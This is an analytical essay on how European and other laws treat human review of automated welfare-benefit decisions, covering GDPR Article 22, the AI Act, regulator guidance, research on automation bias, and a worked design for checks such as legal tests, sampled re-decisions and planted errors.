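Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing or cutting a benefit does. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public body can usually rely only on the third exception, as the Dutch data protection authority told the country's tax administration in the annexes to a letter (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025*, 2025). This matters to claimants because Article 22 guarantees human intervention under the first two exceptions but leaves the choice of safeguards under the third to legislators.

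Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. Under joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an agency can't avoid the article by having a caseworker press a button in every case. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar problem in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that only the lender made a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

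It isn't certain how far the ruling applies to a benefits office. The Court ruled on a probability, whereas the software calculates Anna's supplement from fixed rules. But profiling is only one kind of automated processing under Article 22, so a caseworker who confirms every amount without reading it seems to have just as formal a role as the bank employee. The judgment gives no figure for how much time or knowledge a reviewer needs.

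Article 22 also doesn't require the decision to be correct. The officials and judges who overlooked European law in the Norwegian cases made real decisions, often after careful work, and would have passed any test of meaningful human involvement.

### What the AI Act asks for

The AI Act divides duties between "providers", who develop a system or have it developed, and "deployers", who use it. An agency that builds its own software can be both. The strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

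Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Of the three human factors, Article 26 best covers knowledge. Someone who can't tell whether holiday pay counts as income arguably lacks the "necessary competence" to oversee Anna's payment, although the article doesn't mention knowledge of the underlying law. It doesn't require years of service either, which is sensible because long service is a poor predictor of good overrides. The obvious omission is time to review each case. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file, but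 an agency could comply with the wording and still give a well-trained caseworker 100 cases a day.

Article 4 covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. It originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". A 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The Commission had wanted to remove the employers' duty altogether, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but legislators kept a weaker one. Employers must now take measures to support AI literacy but, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), don't have to guarantee any particular level. The separate competence requirements in Article 26 remain.

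AI literacy in the Act means understanding how to use AI and what its risks are. A course on automation bias would count towards it, but caseworkers could complete that course, become appropriately sceptical of the software, and still not know which household type the benefits statute requires.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also changed the timetable. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the current dates:

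| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, since amended |
| Oversight of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including benefits (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The second date was originally 2 August 2026, so benefit claimants will wait 16 months longer for these protections. High-risk systems already in use by the new date generally come under the Act only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). However, systems intended for public authorities must comply even without a redesign, and the 2024 text gave them until 2 August 2030.

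### Does rules-based benefit software count as AI?

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems that automatically execute rules defined only by people. But it counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI when they infer from encoded knowledge.

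The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition leave a similar tension. They exclude basic data processing that follows explicit instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling, but their examples of AI include an early type of expert system that contains the knowledge of medical specialists and draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Ministerie van BZK's *Handreiking inventarisatie, identificatie en classificatie AI-systemen*, a Dutch government guide, warns that the interpretation of the Act's definitions is still developing.

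Applied to the kinds of software that benefit agencies use, the definition gives different answers:

| Software | Probable status |
|---|---|
| A fixed formula that calculates Anna's supplement | Outside the Act |
| An expert system that asks an official questions and combines coded legal rules to reach a conclusion | Disputable |
| A learned model that picks claims for checking, followed by a fixed formula | The model is inside; the formula alone would be outside |

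The expert system is the hardest to classify. Combining coded rules to reach a conclusion about a claimant looks much like doing so for a patient. But people wrote every legal rule and the program only carries them out, and recital 12 excludes systems of that kind. The answer might depend on whether the program has a separate reasoning component that works out which rules to apply, or runs through them in a fixed order. That would be an odd distinction, since a developer could code the same statute either way and Anna would get the same 200 euros.

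It is also debatable whether only people defined a benefit rule if a language model drafted its code and a lawyer approved it. The finished program may still contain only fixed instructions, in which case it infers no more when it runs than it would if a person had written it.

Systems on either side of this boundary can put claimants at risk. The Act probably wouldn't cover a European agency's use of Robodebt's averaging formula, because the formula is simple arithmetic written by people. The agency's caseworkers would then have no right under Article 26 to training or authority when they confirmed a debt, but they would have that right if a learned model had picked the case for review and the Act treated that model as high-risk.

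The GDPR still applies to software outside the AI Act. Article 22 covers automated decisions whether or not they use AI, and claimants can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision. Administrative law and the benefit statute also apply. For most rules-based systems, then, the practical question about reviewers is what counts as meaningful intervention under Article 22.

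### How regulators judge a meaningful review

The most practical guidance comes from two regulators, the Dutch data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) was published as a consultation draft in March, followed by a final version in July. The draft expressly includes rule-based algorithms, for which the Dutch authority thinks meaningful intervention "can generally be well organized". EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published in September, also covers software without AI but doesn't offer a legal interpretation.

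| | Dutch draft | EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Knowledge and skills to make the decision, plus a general understanding of the algorithm | Expertise in the field where the output is hard to challenge without it |
| Time | Enough for the decision, with no fixed minimum | Enough for the kind of judgement involved |
| Authority | Permission to overrule, without punishment for mistakes | Power to override, without fear of consequences |

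The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, goes further on workload than the text of either regulation. It warned in its August 2025 letter that time pressure or an unclear system can hinder an employee so much that the decision may still count as "solely automated". Staffing could therefore change the legal status of an agency's decisions. If a caseworker has 60 cases a day and time for nine full checks, the other 51 decisions could, on a strict reading, fall under Article 22, and the agency would need a law authorising them as automated decisions. A shorter check may well be enough in simple cases, so 51 is an upper limit.

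Neither regulator says how many minutes a review should take, because the time needed depends on the task. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows someone driving with judging whether it shows an offence. In a benefits office, the equivalent contrast would be between checking a wage against a payslip and deciding whether a sofa counts as someone's main home. The Dutch draft suggests that organisations ask how many assessments a reviewer makes each day and whether there is a minimum. These questions are useful, but an agency can answer them without knowing how long a proper legal check takes.

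The best question about knowledge in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' draft is whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, because it would identify those who have only ever worked with the software. If one person can't master both the law and the software, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests using a team of people with different expertise. The draft also cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers so that they don't accept the software's results uncritically. The EDPS recommends including examples of system failures in training, because research has found that experiencing failures in training can reduce automation bias.

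Formal authority to correct an automated decision can have very little effect in practice. Advisers in the Polish employment offices were allowed to correct the profiling tool, but their handbook warned that the system recorded every change. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer also told staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

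To check whether reviews are meaningful in practice, the Dutch draft suggests tracking how often staff reject the software's output. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final version also calls for monitoring override rates and for manageable workloads. But if the software is right in 98% of cases, a perfect reviewer rejects 2% of its outputs and one who never looks rejects none, a difference of only two percentage points. The draft also suggests deliberately introducing errors to see whether staff detect them. This distinguishes the two reviewers much better, because the perfect reviewer would catch all of the errors and the other would catch none.

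The planted errors have to include mistakes of law as well as misplaced decimal points. The authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to challenge the algorithm, and this seems to have happened in Poland.

It is unclear how much weight the Dutch guidance would have in a dispute. Several organisations that responded to the consultation wanted the authority to clarify the guidance's legal status, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

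### Permission first, safeguards afterwards

UK law used to prohibit organisations from making significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, with some exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows such decisions if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, including the health data usually needed to decide disability benefit claims. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could set standards for reviewers' time or competence without a new act.

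The change is smaller for benefits than it sounds, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions as long as an official was responsible for operating it.

A New Zealand bill of 2026 is likewise meant to widen the use of automated benefit decisions. The main thing to check in any such law is who has to start the human review, because a review that claimants have to request does little for someone who can't see that anything is wrong.

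### Who has to know the law when the rules are written

Almost all of these duties concern the person who reviews a case, and none requires the analyst who left holiday pay out of the specification to know social law. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test their systems and keep documentation. Article 4's AI literacy duty also covers providers' staff, but it doesn't require them to know the law their system applies. Providers of fixed-rule software that falls outside the Act don't have even these duties.

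The Dutch authority's letter to the tax administration comes closest to setting a standard for developers. Under it, developers should base each selection rule either on the law itself or on validated research, and record the reasons. The administration had more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases for closer attention, the oldest from the mid-1990s. Only a few had used machine learning to set or weight their criteria. The letter concerns tax law rather than social law, and the authority was mainly concerned with discrimination, but the same standard would suit benefit software just as well.

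The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that most of the tools lacked a demonstrable justification for their criteria. For 40% of the tools, the criteria came from "general experience", and for almost 15% nobody had recorded where they came from. Nearly 30% had what the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, called a scientific or legal basis. In its response to parliament, the Belastingdienst listed the unproven criteria among the authority's serious concerns, along with human intervention that was sometimes absent or that the Belastingdienst couldn't show to be meaningful.

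Recording a source for every rule helps to expose invented rules, like the Colorado question about beggars, but not a rule whose author cited the right article and misread it. Someone who knows the law has to read the rule to catch that mistake. The Government of the Netherlands' *Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment* (2022), a discussion tool for public bodies, partly meets this need by involving a legal adviser and a subject expert in all four of its parts. (The algorithm developer takes part in only one.) But the tax administration hadn't carried it out for any of its 100 or more tools.

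Administrative law fills part of the gap by regulating the decision instead of the developer. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires agencies to prepare decisions carefully, give reasons and reconsider a decision when someone objects. Whether these duties satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR is unsettled. Another Dutch law allows public bodies to automate decisions that don't involve profiling, but the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, believes this law lacks the suitable safeguards that the GDPR requires. The authority therefore wants agencies to check for each process whether general administrative law and the rest of the GDPR provide those safeguards or whether legislators need to add more.

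Courts can also open developers' choices to challenge. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State, one of the country's highest administrative courts, ruled on software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on nature reserves. It held that public bodies must fully disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind such software without being asked, so that people can contest them. Under the same duty, the body that pays Anna's benefit would have to publish the rule that counts holiday pay, and a welfare adviser could then compare it with the statute.

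German social law addresses a different weakness, the relevant facts that automated systems miss. An agency may issue a fully automated decision only if nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it, and it must take account of relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure wouldn't pick up. This could help a claimant whose situation the system doesn't fully capture, such as someone whose brother is sleeping on the sofa, but it wouldn't help if the system had all the correct facts and applied a wrong rule to them.

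Time limits also make it harder to correct a rule error for everyone affected. Dutch claimants generally have six weeks to object. If Anna lived in the Netherlands and won, the decisions on the other 4,999 people would normally become final after their own six weeks, unless the agency chose to reopen them.

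## Designing oversight around the source of the error

Waiting for Anna to object is a slow way to find a fault in the code. An agency that wants to find such faults itself has to choose checks that can detect them.

### Which check can catch which error

The table compares six checks. It lists outdated rules separately because their code was correct at release but the law has since changed, so a check done only before release can't catch them.

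| Check | Rule error | Case error | Outdated rule | Staff time and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of code | Yes, if the reviewer starts from the statute | No | Only if someone repeats it when the law changes | Hours or days per rule; a lawyer and someone who can read the code |
| Test cases | Yes, for the situations they cover | No | Only if a lawyer updates the expected answers | Hours per rule to write, almost none to rerun; a lawyer to work out the answers |
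| Sampled re-decision | Yes, if the rule affects enough cases | Shows how common they are, but corrects only the sampled files | Yes, if the specialist applies current law | About an hour per file; a specialist in benefit law |
| Case review | Seldom | Yes, with time and the original documents | Seldom | Minutes per case, for every case; a caseworker who knows the benefit |
| Override logs | Yes, if caseworkers notice the error and record why | Only mistakes that recur | Yes, if caseworkers know the new law | Minutes per override and a few hours a week of analysis; an analyst and a lawyer |
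| Appeal analysis | Yes, but late, and only if people appeal | Yes, in the cases that people appeal | Yes, especially after a court changes the reading | A few hours a month; a lawyer who can trace a ruling to the code |

Nobody seems to have tried all six checks on the same set of known errors, so the entries are inferences from how each one works, and the times are rough.

Checking each rule once takes far less staff time than checking every case. Checking 100,000 decisions for 20 minutes each takes about 33,000 hours a year, while a lawyer who spends two seven-hour days on each of 20 rule changes needs 280 hours. Legal review is therefore a much more efficient way to find rule errors, but it won't catch a caseworker's typing errors, such as entering 2,100 instead of 1,200.

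Adding checks doesn't help if all the checkers have learned the same wrong rule, as happened in Norway. At least one checker has to work from the legal sources instead of the agency's own instructions. Independent double coding can also help, provided the two teams don't share a misreading.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection:

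1. The policies protect people only if a reviewer can recognise a wrong output and change it for the better.
2. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably. They accept bad advice and reject good advice. Explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.
3. A safeguard that doesn't work still reassures people. Legislators and the public accept flawed systems that they would otherwise question, and front-line staff take the blame for choices that managers and vendors made.
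4. Agencies should therefore have to justify a system before they use it, with evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public or an elected body should then approve or reject it.

According to Green, part of the difficulty for reviewers is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. Checking the algorithm's decision can be harder for staff than making the decision themselves.

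Green illustrates the shift of blame with a case from Detroit, where police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The technology companies blamed the operators. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green calls the alternative "institutional oversight". An agency would first assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, Green would let software make it largely or entirely alone. Green warns that too much human involvement in such decisions could make the results worse. Anna's formula would qualify once the code had been shown to follow the statute. Deciding whether her brother shares her household takes more judgement, so a person should do that by default.

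Where people and software work together, the agency would test them together before adopting the software, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use it. None of the policies Green surveyed required such a test.

Green's claim that people can't oversee software is the easiest part of the argument to dispute for benefits. Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a caseworker who has the statute can prove a benefit calculation wrong. This doesn't resolve Green's concern that even effective reviewers would make it harder to hold leaders to account for choosing an unjust system. Robodebt's compliance officers, for example, recognised the error but couldn't stop it.

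Public approval is a weaker safeguard than Green's proposal suggests. Robodebt was government policy, so an elected body might well have approved it. A city council also can't tell whether a formula follows the statute unless a lawyer has checked it. And a rule that applied only to algorithms would have missed the Carer's Allowance error, which was in the guidance for staff.

### An experiment in which oversight lowered accuracy

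In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people accept an algorithm more readily when they can correct it, and whether their corrections help. Their 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them students, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and chose to get a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person.

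The researchers chose the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles. They told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't change its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Being able to change it also made them more confident in their predictions, but the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants adjusted 64% of the better recommendations but only 60% of the worst quarter, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones they adjusted.

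Sele and Chugunova conclude in their summary on the Oxford Business Law Blog that a human in the loop is not a "silver bullet". They also write that participants were less likely to adjust an algorithm's recommendations than a person's. In their paper, the result is slightly different. Participants were equally likely to adjust both but changed the algorithm's recommendations by less.

The loss of accuracy was small, and the task gave participants little chance to do better. They had the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback. If a student did far better than those facts would suggest, participants couldn't have seen that on the screen, which may be why they didn't correct the largest errors. By contrast, a caseworker with a payslip and the statute has information that the software lacks or has misused.

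Participants were more willing to use an algorithm when they could overrule it, although overruling it made their answers slightly worse. This is a small-scale version of the false reassurance that Green describes, and it may apply more widely. However, the participants were choosing advice for themselves, and an agency buying software has many other things to consider.

### When caseworkers did catch errors

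The best evidence against Green's argument comes from the Allegheny child-welfare hotline, where experienced staff often departed from miscalculated risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports that should have carried a "mandatory" flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low on the 20-point scale.

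The tool may also have helped staff. After its launch, the share of investigated reports that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%, and the share that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but it shows no sign that staff did worse with the tool than without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that agencies should therefore help staff identify mistakes instead of automating the whole decision.

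Green acknowledges the Allegheny study and contrasts it with research in which wrong algorithmic advice made experts' judgement worse. Both findings can be right, because the hotline staff had the original records, time to inspect them, practice in deciding without a score, and authority to disagree (with a supervisor's approval for flagged reports). A benefits caseworker with 60 files a day and no experience of calculating by hand has few of these advantages. An agency can find out which group its staff resemble by running the kind of test Green wants done before an algorithm is adopted.

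Even the hotline staff corrected only the reports they were handling. They don't seem to have traced the wrong scores to the faulty database queries, so the queries kept producing wrong scores for their colleagues.

### From a caseworker's report to a corrected rule

A caseworker who spots the holiday pay can override Anna's result in minutes. Correcting the rule takes more people. The caseworker has to record which rule looks wrong and why, or the override will help only Anna. A lawyer has to check the rule against the statute, and a developer has to change the code. A tester then adds Anna's facts to the test cases, and somebody searches for earlier decisions that used the faulty version.

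In *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) argue that "human in the loop" should include people who revise the system between decisions. By that definition, a caseworker who reports a faulty rule is overseeing the software even if they aren't allowed to change the payment.

Reports from many caseworkers can make up for the fact that each of them seldom notices anything. Suppose caseworkers report an error in only 1% of the cases it affects, and each case is an independent chance. The chance of at least one report in 200 affected cases is:

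1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

An agency takes about two weeks to make 200 decisions under a rule that affects 5,000 decisions a year, but two years under a rule that affects only 100. Caseworkers' reports are therefore a poor way to find faults in rare exceptions.

Shared training can remove most of this benefit. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the agency's course left out the holiday-pay exclusion, in which case nobody reports the error. If the course did cover it, caseworkers report one affected case in 30. The average reporting rate is still 1%, but the chance of a report in 200 cases falls to 30%. It would still be 30% after 2,000 cases, because caseworkers who were never taught the exclusion would miss the error in the additional cases too.

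An error can also go unreported when a few people handle all the cases. If ten caseworkers each have a 1% chance of knowing the exclusion, and those who know it always report the error, the chance of a report is only about 10%, no matter how many affected cases they see.

Managers can also waste the reports they get. If only one report in ten reaches someone who can act on it, the chance of a useful report in 200 cases is 18%. The real figure would probably be lower, because caseworkers who never get an answer may stop reporting.

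An agency can reduce both problems by naming one person who must answer every report and by accepting reports from welfare advisers and objection staff, who may have learned the law elsewhere.

### Where reports could get lost in a Dutch municipality

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, looked for such breaks around Avola, a rules-based tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system, including its staff and managers.

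In STPA, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a wrongful denial of benefits. They then map who controls whom and what feedback the controllers get. Next, they ask which actions would be unsafe if done wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. Finally, they write scenarios in which those actions lead to a loss.

Eight people took part in the study: four municipal staff, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them annotated maps of the system, which the researchers combined and used for their own analysis.

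In one scenario, Avola recommends refusing an eligible person because the register data is out of date. The caseworker accepts the recommendation because Avola seems to simply apply the law. The claimant complains, and the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If the municipality treats each complaint separately, nobody notices a pattern or asks the developer for a change, and the error continues.

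The municipality's documents make this scenario plausible. Its impact assessment mentioned pre-release "legal tests" but didn't describe them. When asked for error figures, the staff who completed the assessment said that errors occurred but were too marginal to put a number on. The municipality can't know that the errors are marginal without counting them.

A participant from a civil society organisation also pointed out that the city's public algorithm register doesn't describe the conditions under which caseworkers make decisions. de Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may feel unable to disagree with Avola because they are short of time and must justify each deviation in a report that quality assurance staff check. The study can't show whether caseworkers accept wrong results for this reason, because it included no caseworkers or claimants and the researchers deliberately left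 out the developers.

Nouws and Dobbe (2024) argue in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration* that operators' errors often come from their working environment, because earlier design choices left them without the information or resources they needed. A municipality could make it easier for staff to disagree with Avola by asking them for only one sentence and a reference to the relevant rule. It could also have quality staff examine a random sample of acceptances as closely as they examine deviations, so that agreeing with Avola is no longer a way to avoid scrutiny.

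STPA shows where an agency might need a check but gives no probabilities. The ombudsman's staff also found the maps of limited use in their own work, which starts from what happened to a person.

### A worked design for one agency

Take an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, or 400 per working day, and changes 20 rules a year. One case in five depends on a legal classification such as "shared household". These numbers are invented, and so are the staff times below. The design has five parts, with very uneven evidence behind them:

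| Part | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Legal tests before release | Not as a package; the bankruptcy experiment shows the errors they should catch, but not how many they would catch |
| Cap on cases per reviewer | No known trial; the case for it is arithmetic |
| Random re-decision | Partly; a US agency ran random reviews for years, with disappointing results |
| Power to suspend a rule | No known trial |
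| Planted errors to measure review | In experiments, but there is little evidence on routine use in benefits offices |

Before each release, a lawyer who didn't write the specification works out the expected answers from the statute, without seeing the program's output. A rule with four yes-or-no conditions has 16 combinations, which take four hours at 15 minutes each. The tester also reruns every older test, and nobody releases the change until a lawyer has explained each difference. The agency publishes the tests with the version of the statute they apply to, so that an ombudsman can see what "legal tests" means.

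Reviewers then concentrate on the 80 cases a day that need a legal classification. EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and allows a lighter approach elsewhere. The agency might therefore also send reviewers every demand for repayment. The software decides the remaining cases alone if the law permits.

At four minutes of handling and 20 of checking per case, 15 cases take six hours. A cap of 15 a day leaves each reviewer an hour for writing reports, and the agency needs six reviewers for 80 cases. If more cases arrive, they wait. Waiting can hurt claimants too, so urgent cases go first and managers have to add staff when the queue grows. But managers can see a queue growing, while they may not notice for years that a reviewer is reading less carefully.

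### How many files to decide again

Each quarter, specialists decide a random sample of files again from the original evidence, including files that no reviewer saw. The sample size depends on the expected error rate (p) and the margin of error the agency will accept (E). For 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

If the agency expects 5% of decisions to be wrong and accepts a margin of error of two percentage points, it needs to check 457 files. If 23 of them are wrong, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. Halving the margin would take about 1,825 files. At an hour per file, checking 457 files a quarter takes 35 hours a week, which is one full-time specialist before allowing for holidays.

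A sample of 457 decisions has a 99% chance of including at least one affected by a rule that applies to 1% of decisions. For a rule that applies to one decision in 1,000, the chance is only 37%. The agency therefore also samples 29 of the first cases that each changed rule affects. If the new rule gives a wrong result in a tenth of such cases, the 29 have a 95% chance of including at least one error. For 20 changes a year, this adds 580 files, or about a third of a full-time post.

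The specialists should make their own decision before they see the first one. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants before or after seeing advice from a supposed AI system, and incorrect advice affected their judgement. Green also cites evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

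Officials can reach different answers without anyone making a mistake. According to *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the US Department of Veterans Affairs acknowledged that equally competent officials could decide the same evidence differently. Two specialists could likewise disagree about the brother on Anna's sofa. The agency should ask its legal department to settle the question and count such cases separately. Otherwise, its error rate will partly measure how unclear the law is.

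An American programme shows that sampling alone may achieve little. For nearly 15 years, full-time attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft. *Quality review of mass adjudication* examines the programme using nearly 600,000 cases. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, the researchers call the results "sobering" and think the programme is unlikely to solve the Board's longstanding quality problems.

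The Board nevertheless reported 94% accuracy. The researchers concluded that this figure was inaccurate, and Medical Xpress (2019) quotes a description of it as "an essentially arbitrary number". *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion study drawing on interviews with senior officials at three US agencies, found deep tensions and ambiguities in what the officials wanted quality assurance to do.

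The worked design differs from the Board's programme in two ways that might help, though their effect on results is unknown. Its specialists don't start from a draft, and they report any faults they find in the rules to the developers, instead of writing only to the person who decided the case. The Board still checks a random sample every month, but GAO found that the Board hadn't fully assessed why common errors occur.

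### Stopping a faulty rule

Somebody needs the power to suspend a suspect rule in the software before developers have repaired it, and this design gives that power to a senior lawyer who reports neither to the development team nor to anyone with a savings target. One credible report is enough to start an assessment, and the lawyer has two working days to decide whether to suspend the rule. The head of the agency can reverse a suspension but must publish the reasons, because the leaders of Robodebt could dismiss internal warnings without explaining themselves to anyone outside.

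The statute still applies while a rule is suspended, so caseworkers decide the affected cases by hand. If the rule affects 5% of decisions, that is 20 cases a day. At 24 minutes each, they take eight hours, a little more than one caseworker's day. If the rule is wrong, each day the agency delays suspending it produces 20 wrong decisions. Even if only one in four one-day suspensions proves justified, the agency avoids 20 wrong decisions for fewer than five caseworker days of extra work.

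This doesn't work for a rule that affects most claims. If the rule affected 60% of decisions, the agency would immediately need about 14 extra caseworkers. The agency could instead keep paying under the reading of the rule that favours the claimant, mark those decisions as provisional, and promise not to reclaim the difference. Legislators might have to authorise this in advance.

The software should also store which version of each rule it used for each decision. When a lawyer confirms that the holiday-pay rule is wrong, the agency can find and reopen all 5,000 decisions without waiting for anyone to object.

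### Measuring whether review works

Each month, the agency adds files with known errors and files known to be correct to the reviewers' queues, and keeps the resulting decisions from reaching claimants. Half the errors are wrong entries and half are misapplied rules, because a reviewer may be good at finding one kind and poor at finding the other. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 errors, their true detection rate is probably between 46% and 72%, so a small change from one month to the next is not good evidence that their performance has changed.

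The correct files show how often reviewers introduce errors. When the software is nearly always right, reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. The agency should also run this test before launch, and decide beforehand what result would make it redesign or drop the review.

It should also track how long each report waits for an answer and how many days it takes to suspend a faulty rule after the first report. For every confirmed rule error, it should record which check found the error and how many decisions had been affected by then. After a few years, these records would show whether the legal tests or the sampled files find more errors, and how often a claimant's appeal still finds them first.
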